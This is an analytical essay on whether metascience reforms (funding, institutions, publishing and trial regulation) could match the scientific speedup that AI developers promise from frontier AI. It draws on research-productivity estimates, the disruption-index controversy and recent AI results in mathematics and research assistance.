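# Could metascience reforms deliver the scientific gains promised for advanced AI?

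## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Metascience is the study of how people do, fund and publish science, with the aim of improving it. Metascientists compare funding methods, set up new kinds of research institute and try to make published results more reliable. This young field had little to do with artificial intelligence until the companies building the most capable AI systems began to justify their work by what it would do for science. They expect advanced AI to produce decades of progress in a few years, above all in medicine, and this has become one of the main arguments for building it quickly.

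A rival view is that the way societies fund, organise, test and regulate research holds science back more than a shortage of intelligence does. If so, reform could deliver much of the same gain with less risk, which would remove one argument for racing (developing stronger AI as fast as possible, which leaves less time for safety work). But people hold different versions of this view, some stronger than others, and evidence that settles one version can have no bearing on another.

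Research productivity is progress per unit of research effort. A research multiplier is the factor by which a reform or tool raises research productivity. Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems of the day and the stronger ones their developers are trying to build. Existing AI means the systems already available, which people would keep using if work on stronger ones slowed.

### What the developers promise

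The most detailed version of the promise is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He guesses that AI could give humanity "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years". He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a technique for measuring living systems or intervening in them, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly. This suggests to him that a shortage of skill limits the rate of discovery, and that much more skill could raise it at least tenfold. He doesn't predict a hundredfold increase because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

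The promised period begins only when "powerful AI" exists. By this Amodei means a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can work unsupervised for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, called such a system likely if current trends held for another year or two. The promised period would then end between 2032 and 2038.

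Fifty years of progress in five and a hundred years in ten both amount to a tenfold speedup, so that is the natural benchmark for reform. The benchmark is loose because it compares progress per calendar year, whereas a research multiplier compares progress for the same effort, and millions of AI researchers would add a great deal of effort. The tenfold figure can be read as a research multiplier only if effort means human work alone, with AI treated as a tool and the cost of data centres left out.

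The tenfold figure also refers to discoveries, and Amodei applies it to health through a list of outcomes that he admits rests on no rigorous method. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by about 64% in fifty years and 87% in a hundred. The reduction of 95% or more that he thinks possible would take nearly 150 years, so for cancer the promised speedup is closer to fifteenfold than tenfold, and larger still if it takes less than ten years.

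Other developers have been less exact. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote of "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", but this was a conditional statement about research on AI itself. Altman also made a broader claim, which the rival view directly contradicts, that intelligence and energy have been "the fundamental limiters on human progress for a long time". Altman added that with both in abundance "(and good governance)" we could in theory have anything else, though a reformer would put most of the weight on good governance.

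Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told CBS News in April 2025 that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, and that AI might cut the time to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. He has since said that moving drug discovery from the laboratory bench into simulation could make it "1,000 times more efficient" (Fortune, 2026). Neither figure covers testing drugs in people.

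In a post from the summer of 2026, Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). In the same post, which Willison (2026) reproduced, he dismissed the line about AI curing cancer as "more a cliche than it is inspiring". Yet three months later, while pitching Anthropic's shares to investors, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). The company's prospectus is more cautious and refers to AI "potentially curing" such diseases, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* (2026). The spoken claim is easier to test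 because it has a deadline, which, counted from when he spoke, falls before the end of 2036.

### What metascience has to offer

The metascience movement owes much to psychology's replication crisis. For decades, Paul Meehl and a few other researchers warned that the field's statistical habits were producing false results, but little changed. Then Brian Nosek and the Open Science Collaboration repeated a large number of published experiments, and many did not produce the original results. Nintil's *Limits and Possibilities of Metascience*, an essay by a long-standing participant in metascience, credits this project with the reforms that followed, because theoretical arguments alone had persuaded hardly anyone.

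Metascience also grew out of worry about the pace of discovery. In 2018 the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen argued in *The Atlantic* that science was yielding less for the money spent on it. A year later Collison and the economist Tyler Cowen launched what they called "progress studies". Big Think (2025) describes a community that has since moved from diagnosing problems to building institutions.

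There are four main kinds of metascience reform. One kind changes how funders allocate money. American public funders mostly give small grants to individual laboratory heads, a system that critics think rewards safe projects. Alternatives include the partial lottery, which picks at random from the applications that reviewers consider good enough, and "pull" funding, which pays for a result instead of a plan. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with £1 billion of public money, lets programme directors choose a theme and recruit people to pursue it.

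Other reforms create new kinds of institution. A focused research organisation is a temporary team funded to build one scientific tool or dataset that neither universities nor firms would build. E11 Bio, for instance, is trying to make mapping the brain's wiring far cheaper.

Reforms to research practice and publishing grew most directly out of the replication crisis. With a registered report, a journal accepts a study for publication before anyone knows the result, so the researchers have less reason to look for a striking one. More radically, a collaboration around the Astera Institute, a research foundation, has given up journal articles and instead releases its datasets, laboratory notebooks and chat logs.

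It is debatable whether metascience includes the regulation of clinical trials, meaning how much testing regulators demand and which endpoints they accept (an endpoint is the outcome a trial measures to decide whether a treatment works). Including trial rules makes the rival claim much stronger in medicine, the field where AI developers promise the most, because without them reformers have little to offer against some of the slowest steps. The broader definition seems more useful, since governments can change trial rules whether or not doing so is called metascience.

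Some of Amodei's evidence supports the reformers' case. To show that biology needs more intelligence, he points out that great discoveries often come years later than they could have. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. But he also blames "lack of support from the scientific community for promising directions", and gives the inventor of mRNA vaccines as an example. Either a shortage of brilliant people or a funding system that turns them away would produce such delays, so we can't tell from the delays alone which was the cause.

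### Three versions of the rival claim

To distinguish the versions of the claim, let one field's pace of progress over the next ten years be 1 under today's institutions, with today's use of existing AI. Let *r* be its pace with reformed institutions and existing AI in full use, *f* its pace with frontier AI and no reform, and *b* its pace with both reform and frontier AI. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate what each version would look like if true.

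| Version | *r* (reform and existing AI) | *f* (frontier AI, no reform) | *b* (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Middle | 3.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Weak | 1.5 | 2 | 8 |

The strong version of the claim is that reform alone matches frontier AI, so *r* is at least as large as *f* across science as a whole, even after subtracting whatever existing AI contributes to *r*. Supporting this would require reforms with very large measured multipliers. If frontier AI delivers a factor of ten, ten non-overlapping reforms that each add 25% would fall slightly short, compounding to a factor of 9.3.

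The strong version could also be true just because *f* is tiny. If regulators and laboratories block nearly everything frontier AI produces, even a weak reform would match it. That would be a poor reason to prefer reform, so the comparison needs *b* as well as *f*.

Few people defend the strong version outright. Some opponents of rapid AI development come close when they list technologies, such as nuclear power, that could keep civilisation advancing for a while without stronger AI, but they tend to present these more as hopes than forecasts. Metascientists are cautious. *Limits and Possibilities of Metascience* argues that the gains are often marginal, and so hard to measure that it is difficult to know what to recommend. Its author thinks it quite possible that a single blog post about American immigration will prove more useful than nearly all of their work on metascience.

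Nielsen helped to start the movement, but his view also counts against the strong version. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) takes seriously the objection that science has bottlenecks (stages that limit the speed of the whole process) other than intelligence. He still expects superintelligent AI to remove many of them and speed up science greatly, with new bottlenecks appearing later. He has no obvious motive to exaggerate the benefits of such AI, since he regards it as a possible threat to human survival.

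The middle version is more modest and, from what I know of the debate, closer to what critics of the promise tend to mean.

The claim is that reform plus existing AI delivers most of the gain in the fields people care about, above all medicine. If "most" means more than half, *r* − 1 must exceed half of *b* − 1. In the middle row of the table, reform and existing AI supply 2.5 of the 4 available points.

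An August 2026 article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, took a position close to this one. It argued that turning intelligence into cures takes instruments, institutions and above all data from living bodies, which accumulate only as fast as biological processes allow. It held that existing AI already makes a major difference where good data exist but is premature where they don't. It therefore recommended using existing AI now, gathering the missing data and repairing America's biomedical research institutions. The article also drew on Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development and wants more and faster early-stage human trials.

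Testing the middle version requires evidence on how much of the delay in medicine comes from steps that no amount of intelligence can shorten, and on how far reform can shorten them. It also requires an estimate of what frontier AI would add once the reforms were in place, which is the hardest part because nobody has built those systems yet. "Existing AI" should be defined as of a fixed date, such as the end of 2026. Otherwise, the middle version would become easier to support as the systems on the market improve each year.

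On the weak version, AI's gains will not arrive without reform, which means that *f* stays low while *b* is high. Economists would call reform and AI complements, because each makes the other worth more. The best-known advocate of this version is Amodei himself. In June 2026 he wrote that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and that "without reforms, AI will simply jam or overload this system".

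This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 essay, which assumed that drugs with large effects could get through in about a year, leaving time for "a few tries" within the decade. If each try takes seven or eight years, a decade allows only one complete try. Amodei answers that better drugs need smaller trials and qualify for faster approval, which may well be right for some of them. Evidence for the weak version would be a growing backlog of promising AI-designed drugs waiting for trials, or countries with quicker trials getting more out of the same AI. This version is probably the easiest to support, but it gives the least support to anyone who wants to slow AI down, since a person can accept all of it and conclude that the world should race to build AI and carry out the reforms at the same time.

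### Comparisons that mislead

A common mistake is to compare one side's best case with the status quo for the other. An AI enthusiast compares a future with millions of tireless geniuses to science under today's grant committees and drug regulators, and attributes the whole difference to AI. Some of that difference depends on the committees and regulators changing too. In the notation, the enthusiast has credited frontier AI with *b* when AI alone would give *f*.

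Reformers make the same mistake in reverse. They imagine funders who back every good idea and trials that take half the time, and compare these with AI's record so far. As of August 2026, according to Transformer, no drug on the market had been labelled as AI-discovered. A fair comparison uses the same year and the same degree of optimism for both. If it considers frontier AI as it might be in 2036, it should consider only the reforms that legislatures and universities would plausibly have adopted by then.

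The other mistake is to count papers as progress. The psychology literature before the replication crisis was large and growing, and a good part of it was wrong. Citation counts are not much better. When the US National Institutes of Health proposed to cap the funding of any one laboratory, supporters could point to citation-based measures on which big laboratories looked inefficient, but Nintil found that the conclusion depended on how one measured productivity. If Amodei is right that about one discovery a year drives most progress in biology, a count of papers would barely reflect those discoveries.

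Even a count of real discoveries can mislead if it measures too early a stage of the process. In July 2021 DeepMind released structures predicted by AlphaFold for every protein in the human body. Transformer recounts that human researchers had needed about fifty years to work out half of them. The release therefore amounted to roughly a century of progress in protein structures, far more than Amodei promises, but five years later it had led to almost no cures. A better measure for medicine is years of healthy life or, failing that, the number of treatments that work much better than earlier ones. Both take years to observe, which is presumably why people keep counting papers instead.

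## Measuring whether science has slowed, and why

Paper counts help explain why people suspect a slowdown. In *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor report that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress held steady or slowed on every measure they could find. Science could be making less progress in total, or the same progress with far more people and money. The evidence for a fall in progress per unit of effort is much stronger than the evidence for a fall in total progress.

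Nobel prizes offer a rough check on the total. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare prize-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, and the scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones. The economist Matt Clancy found that about 90% of the papers behind the 1970 prizes had appeared in the previous twenty years, compared with only about half for the 2015 prizes. Great discoveries may have become rarer, or recognition may take longer. Neither result suggests a collapse, but the number of scientists grew enormously over the same decades, so a steady flow of great discoveries means fewer per scientist.

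### Progress per researcher

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, is the best-known attempt to measure research productivity. They divided the yearly percentage growth of a useful quantity, such as the yield of a crop, by the number of "effective researchers" working to raise it. They counted effective researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker. A firm that spends $10 million on research when such workers earn $100,000 therefore has 100 effective researchers, even if half the money goes on equipment.

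The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s (Moore's law). Keeping up that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as it did at the start. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but in most cases the research effort behind them grew much faster.

In medicine, the economists compared falling death rates from cancer and heart disease with the number of publications on each disease, which they used as a measure of research effort. They again found that each further improvement took more work. Publication counts are more defensible as a measure of effort than of progress, but they overstate how much effort has grown if researchers now split the same work into more papers.

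Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) also report, in *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, that new drug approvals per effective researcher fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then recovered somewhat, so that the overall fall by 2014 was fivefold. Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Both figures count minor and major drugs equally, a limitation Bloom and colleagues acknowledge.

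For the whole American economy, the economists used total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. On their main estimate, research productivity fell by 5.1% a year between 1930 and 2015, halving about every 14 years. Most of that decline reflects growth in the effective number of researchers, which rose by 4.3% a year. The remaining 0.8 percentage points reflect slower growth in total factor productivity.

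### The growth equation

The economists connect these measurements with a simple equation:

growth of A = α × S × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which for a whole economy means total factor productivity, and its growth is its annual percentage increase. S is the number of effective researchers. The constant α converts their effort into growth, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Research productivity, which is growth divided by S, therefore equals α × A^(−β). If β is above zero, the number of researchers has to keep rising to hold growth steady, whereas a fixed number would be enough if β were zero.

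Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.1 for the whole economy, which means that each doubling of technology cuts research productivity by a factor of 2^3.1, or about 8.6. They calculate β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of technology. A fall of 5.1% and a β of 3.1 therefore imply that technology grew by about 1.65% a year.

The table shows results from the appendix for several fields. The economists worried that the average graduate became less able as more people went to college, so that graduate wages understated the rising cost of hiring a good researcher. These figures therefore assume that researchers' wages rose one percentage point a year faster than in the main estimates, which makes every decline one point smaller.

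| Quantity | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 |
| Productivity of US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −5.2% to −8.9% | 3.8 to 6.4 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | +2.3% to −2.4% | −1.7 to 1.8 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −2.5% | not estimated |
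| Sales of listed companies | three decades | −10.1% | 1.0 |

The ranges for crops come from narrower and broader definitions of crop research. On one of them, research productivity in cotton actually rose.

The β for chips is only 0.2, even though the field needed 18 times as many researchers, because β measures how much harder further growth becomes with each doubling of the technology, and chips doubled about 21 times in the period. A β of 0.2 means each doubling makes further growth about 15% harder, which compounds to roughly 18 times harder after 21 doublings. Technology in the whole economy improves far more slowly, and each doubling adds far more difficulty than it does for chips.

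The equation that gives a β of 3.1 assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice the growth, although some of them would duplicate each other's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a version in which doubling the researchers raises growth by only about 68%, which lowers β to 2.4. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of statistical methods, warns that Bloom and colleagues' technique can go badly wrong when the data are noisy, though it accepts their results in the cases where they used it. A β between 2.4 and 3.1 seems reasonable for the American economy, and no plausible correction brings it close to zero.

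A more basic objection is that measuring progress in percentages makes earlier gains look larger than equal gains made later. An extra bushel of corn per acre is a 1.7% improvement when the yield is 60 bushels and a 0.6% improvement when it is 160, so a team that adds one bushel every year will appear to be getting worse. This matters a good deal for crops but less for the whole economy, where progress per researcher still falls by about 3.5% a year when counted in absolute steps.

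Another weakness of whole-economy figures is that anything that stops firms from using good ideas also lowers total factor productivity, which economists calculate as whatever growth labour and capital can't explain. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth lagged. In growth models, this implies that each researcher has become less effective, but that doesn't follow if something other than research held growth back. The figures for chips and crops are more convincing on this point because they track a physical result.

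### The dispute over disruptive papers

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published a different kind of evidence in *Nature*. They used the CD index, which scores a paper or patent by the way later work cites it. If later authors cite a paper without citing the older work it drew on, the paper has presumably replaced that older work. If they cite both, it has probably just added to it. The formula is

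CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. Scores run from −1 to +1. A paper with six later works of type F, two of type B and two of type R would score 0.4.

Park and colleagues calculated the index for almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Curry and Waltman (2026) recount in *Disruption eruption* that the average fell by around 90% between 1945 and 2010, to close to zero. The number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant while the total rose sharply, so the lower average did not mean that breakthroughs had stopped.

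*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) traced most of the fall to missing data. When a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so the paper gets the highest possible score, 1, as soon as anybody cites it. Such blank entries became rarer as record-keeping improved, which lowered the average score. Park and colleagues' charts didn't show the large group of papers scoring 1, because a bug in the plotting software dropped the highest values.

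When Holst and colleagues removed the perfect scores, the decline for papers almost disappeared and the decline for patents shrank substantially. They then checked the original documents for a random sample of the blank entries and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references. I think their most damaging result came from re-examining a test in the original article, in which a program shuffles citations at random but leaves each paper with the same number of references. Shuffled citations contain no information about which ideas replaced which, yet the average score fell almost exactly as it had in the real data.

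The index has another problem, which better records would not fix. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, show that it drifts downwards as the volume of research grows. Reference lists have become longer, so a later author who cites a paper is more likely to cite one of its references too, whatever the paper achieved.

*Nature* published the critique by Holst and colleagues in August 2026, three years after the original article, together with a reply in which Park and colleagues criticised its data and methods. Holst and colleagues then responded online. One difficulty is that Park and colleagues had used a commercial database they weren't allowed to share, so their critics did much of the re-analysis on another one. The dispute was still open in October, but Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, saw signs of a possible compromise in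 an account by the science writer Nicola Jones. Funk himself now says that citation data are "kind of far from the thing that we really want to measure".

On the evidence so far, a reasonable compromise would be to drop the headline figure of 90%, treat the trend for papers as unproven and accept that patents may have become somewhat less disruptive. Other measures may eventually settle the question. *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes one that places each paper or patent in a map of research as a whole, instead of using only its immediate citations.

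People keep basing policy on the index. The Trump administration cited the 2023 article in its plan to restructure American research funding. In 2026 a paper in *Science* used the index to argue that scientists become less disruptive with age, and linked this to the end of mandatory retirement. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that the index can't support such conclusions.

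Another citation study, by Johan Chu and James Evans (2021), does not use the CD index. They examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that, as a field grows, "a deluge of new publications entrenches top-cited papers". They argue that scholars can read only so much, so when too many papers are published they fall back on the famous ones, and a new idea struggles to gain enough readers to become established. The pattern fits that explanation, but it would also appear if the famous papers in mature fields were right.

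With the disruption index in doubt, the case for a decline rests mainly on Bloom and colleagues. That case is still strong, but it concerns research productivity and doesn't show that science as a whole is producing less than it used to.

### How much of the decline could reform recover?

In a column for VoxEU, Bloom and colleagues admitted that the cause of the decline is harder to establish than the decline itself. The comparison with AI depends on that cause. Researchers may have used up the easy discoveries, or may need to learn more before they can contribute, and no funding agency can reverse either. Or they may be losing time to grant applications, avoiding risky projects and working under funders who choose badly, all of which reform could change.

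Research productivity has also fallen inside private companies, which is evidence that grant committees didn't cause the decline. Company researchers mostly don't apply to public agencies for grants, and a company that picks bad projects loses money. Among listed American companies, research productivity fell by about 10% a year measured by sales, and by about 3% a year measured by sales per employee, on the more cautious wage assumption.

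These company figures are imperfect, since a firm's sales also fall when a rival invents something better. Companies also depend on university science and have slow committees of their own. But the chip industry had strong commercial reasons to spend its research money well, and it still needed 18 times as many researchers. That increase is hard to blame on how governments award grants, and it is probably the best evidence that much of the decline comes from depletion.

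Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that depletion explains so much. They point out that people have often declared a field exhausted just before a revolution, as with physics in the 1890s, and that new fields such as genetics and computer science keep supplying easy discoveries. In their view, depletion can at best partly explain slowdowns within fields. But the whole-economy figures already include the benefits of genetics and computing, and research productivity still fell. New fields have evidently not arrived fast enough, or yielded enough, to offset declining returns in older ones.

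In 2009, the economist Benjamin Jones described a second cause, which he called the burden of knowledge. As a field advances, newcomers have more to learn before they reach its frontier. They can study for longer, specialise more narrowly or work in larger teams, and Jones found all three trends among inventors. Reform could shorten doctorates or make teamwork easier, but it can't reduce how much there is to know.

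Some of the decline in research productivity may be due to the researchers rather than to ideas getting harder to find. Ekerdt and Wu argued in 2024 that the rapid expansion of American research drew in less able people, lowering researchers' average ability by between 37% and 53%. That alone would cut research productivity by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.1. Removing the less able researchers would raise the average without producing more discoveries, so reformers would gain little by trying to reverse this part of the decline.

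Finding better researchers would help more. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2021) asks how many talented people the world has missed because China and India were poor and because barriers kept women from becoming inventors. This loss is recoverable in principle, but much of the recovery depends on schools and economic development, which metascientists don't control.

The evidence on waste is less complete. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of American universities and federal agencies, has surveyed academics who lead federally funded projects. They reported spending 42% of their research time on administrative requirements, including grant proposals, in both 2005 and 2012, and 44% in 2018. Abolishing all these requirements would give them nearly 80% more time for research, although some, such as safety checks, are worth having. But the share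 barely changed in thirteen years, so paperwork can't explain much of the decline over that period.

If funders had always wasted half of all research effort, that waste would not have contributed to the decline in research productivity, but eliminating it would double productivity. The total gain available from reform is therefore not the same as the recoverable part of the decline, though people on both sides of the debate tend to confuse the two.

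Researchers do seem to have become more cautious, although their paperwork does not seem to have grown. Andrey Rzhetsky and colleagues found that biomedical researchers concentrate too heavily on molecules already known to be important, and that this has worsened over time. Caution makes sense for the individual researcher, because a safe experiment will probably yield a paper and a risky one may yield nothing after years of work. The crowding that Chu and Evans describe also encourages caution. Universities contribute to both caution and crowding when they hire and promote people by the number of papers they publish, but they can change those rules.

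Companies waste effort too. Bloom and colleagues mention research suggesting that drug companies increasingly repeat each other's failed projects. A firm that abandons a compound has little reason to tell its competitors, who may then spend years reaching the same result. Requiring companies to share negative results could prevent some of this duplication, so falling productivity in private firms doesn't prove that reform can't help them.

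The loss from funders choosing the wrong projects is harder to estimate. According to Curry, Matt Faherty interviewed 31 people who had worked for the US National Science Foundation or received its money, and concluded that many reforms look promising but nobody yet knows which work.

Institutional failure is very unlikely to explain the whole decline, although some reformers think it does. At 5.1% a year, research productivity falls about 13-fold in fifty years. Even if there had been no waste fifty years ago, waste could explain the whole fall only if it now destroyed about 92% of what researchers could achieve. If waste had grown from nothing to half, it would explain only a twofold fall, leaving a factor of more than six for depletion, the burden of knowledge and everything else. Similarly, eliminating waste could match the tenfold speedup that Amodei expects from AI only if 90% of potential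 progress is wasted today.

Treating β as a law of nature would be the opposite error. Economists estimated it under twentieth-century institutions, so it includes the effects of anything that got worse as technology advanced, such as timidity and overcrowded journals. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* disputes that the decline is inherent in ideas at all. That seems to me to go too far, given the evidence from chips, but drug development does show that research productivity can recover. It was down 11-fold in 2007 and only fivefold in 2014, so it more than doubled in seven years. Easy discoveries aren't replenished once they've been made, so the recovery probably had another cause. Better tools, easier approval or a shift towards different kinds of drug might explain it, and people can choose at least some of these.

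My best guess is that depletion and the burden of knowledge account for most of the decline, and that growing waste accounts for a smaller part that is still worth recovering. Reform could also reduce waste that has stayed constant, which doesn't contribute to the decline. A reform multiplier of two is compatible with everything above, but a multiplier of ten would need evidence other than the decline.

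### Has AI overtaken the pessimism?

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks AI has made much of this debate obsolete. In *A golden age of science is coming*, published in October, Smith (2026) recalls that only a few years ago many clever people thought science was in terminal decline. They assumed that research needed human brains, which are scarce and take decades to train. He argues that AI agents remove the limit on the number of researchers, since anyone with enough chips and electricity can run more of them. They also remove the burden of knowledge, because an AI can quickly absorb a whole literature and show human scientists where the frontier lies.

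Smith points to early results in drug discovery, fusion reactor design and quantum computing, but calls them "just very minor, preliminary efforts" and says it is far too early to know how much AI will raise productivity growth. So the claim that AI has made the pessimism outdated is still mostly a forecast about what a huge supply of researchers will do.

In the growth equation, that supply raises S but doesn't change β. Smith accepts that AI may eventually run into diminishing returns, and with a β of 3.1 this could happen quite soon. A tenfold rise in S would raise growth tenfold at first, but a single doubling of technology would cancel nearly all of the gain unless S kept rising. His argument about the burden of knowledge is stronger, because the burden is one of the causes that reform can't undo and AI plausibly can. But existing AI already reads and summarises scientific literature,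 so some of the relief should come even without stronger AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to make another of the causes worse. If science suffers from too many papers competing for too little attention, tools that let everyone write papers faster will add more papers without easing the shortage of attention. AI could help readers find the good papers, but Narayanan and Kapoor think existing search tools have tended to steer readers towards work that is already famous. As long as universities reward researchers for the number of papers they publish, many will use AI to write more.

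## Estimating what AI adds to research

AI's effect on research is easiest to see in mathematics, where all the work can be done on a computer. In November 2026 a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In the same month OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent describes how quickly the work grows as a computer multiplies larger grids of numbers. At 9/4, doubling the size of two very large grids makes the work about 4.8 times greater, compared with about 5.2 times for the best earlier methods. The proof also rules out any lower exponent, although many researchers had expected it to be 2, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026).

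OpenAI's models also improved the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The usual method takes about n log n steps for a signal of n points. In October OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that take very slightly fewer, one of the results that gave Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) its title. In November the company proved that the fewest steps possible, in the standard model of such calculations, is about n times the square root of log n. For a million points, log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the saving could be large, but these formulas leave out constant factors, which often decide whether a method is useful in practice.

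On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved kind of transformation) on a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't, so the answer is no. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a 2026 post on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an unreleased model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

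Theoretical physics has a similar example. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) describes challenging AI companies to complete a calculation from his former field, the study of how particles scatter in a simplified theory. He wanted a task that was hard because of the amount of computing it seemed to need, since nobody can tell in advance how hard a new idea will be to find. Claude finished the calculation about a month later.

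AI has settled several famous problems in a few months, far more than mathematicians usually manage, so it has probably already passed the tenfold benchmark for this kind of work. But famous problems are a flattering measure, because AI companies use them to show off their models, as Hall (2026) points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, and failed attempts get much less publicity. The less visible parts of mathematics, such as working out which theories are worth building, are also hard to count.

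Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, attributes the contrast with biology to the time and money that testing takes. In mathematics and programming, an AI system can generate huge numbers of candidate solutions and test each one at almost no cost. Biological tests are slow and expensive, and often answer only part of the question, so the AI system has fewer results to learn from and gets them later.

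Even research done entirely on computers can be limited by things other than thinking. AI companies, for example, test new ideas by training models, which ties up scarce chips. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR is an outside evaluator with access to the company's internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it. If the estimate is roughly right, a field that uses AI more heavily than almost any other is moving about twice as fast as before.

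### What scientists use AI for

The broadest measurements come from AI companies, which can see how scientists use their products but have an interest in the results. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), by Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones, Lukas Althoff and colleagues, covers 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026 and a survey of 528 researchers.

The economists used SciNet, a dataset that Althoff built with Cristian Alamos, to compare these sessions with the work scientists do. It divides science into 34 fields and 7,262 tasks, such as running a statistical test or purifying a mixture, and estimates how many hours a year researchers spend on each task. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, language models wrote the task descriptions in the format of the US Labor Department's database of occupations.

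A language model then assigned each session to a task. When the economists tested it on 5,000 invented transcripts with known answers, it identified the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time. The results for whole fields and broad kinds of work are therefore more reliable than those for single tasks.

Data analysis takes 27.6% of research time but makes up 48.1% of the research sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Gathering data takes 28.6% of the time but makes up only about 12% of the sessions, and coming up with ideas takes 7.1% of the time and makes up about 2%. The surveyed researchers considered ideas and data the two most important things for new discoveries, yet they use AI relatively little for either.

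The pattern seems to follow what AI is good at. The economists had a language model compare tasks in pairs and judge which one AI could do better, then combined the judgments into a ranking, much as chess ratings are calculated from individual games. Physical tasks ranked low. Tasks suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model on problems with automatic scoring, tended to rank higher, with a correlation of 0.78.

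Other companies' data look similar. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. Of the scientists they surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But these scientists had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so their optimism is not surprising.

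### From hours saved to discoveries

Anthropic's economists used an economic model to estimate how much more research scientists could do with the same budget. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the fullest account of the steps. The economists defined five levels of AI involvement, in which AI replaces 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the human hours in a task. They assigned each task a level based on how well AI can do it. Adding up the tasks, they estimated that today's AI could take over between 27% and 52% of the research hours in a field, with a median of 38%, if everyone used it fully.

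The next step in the estimate is to include the cost of AI. It assumes that an hour of a researcher's time costs $95, an hour of an AI agent's time costs $30, and an agent needs 0.2 hours to do one hour of a researcher's work. Replacing $95 of human work therefore costs $6. Researchers can spend the savings on more research, including the stages where AI doesn't help.

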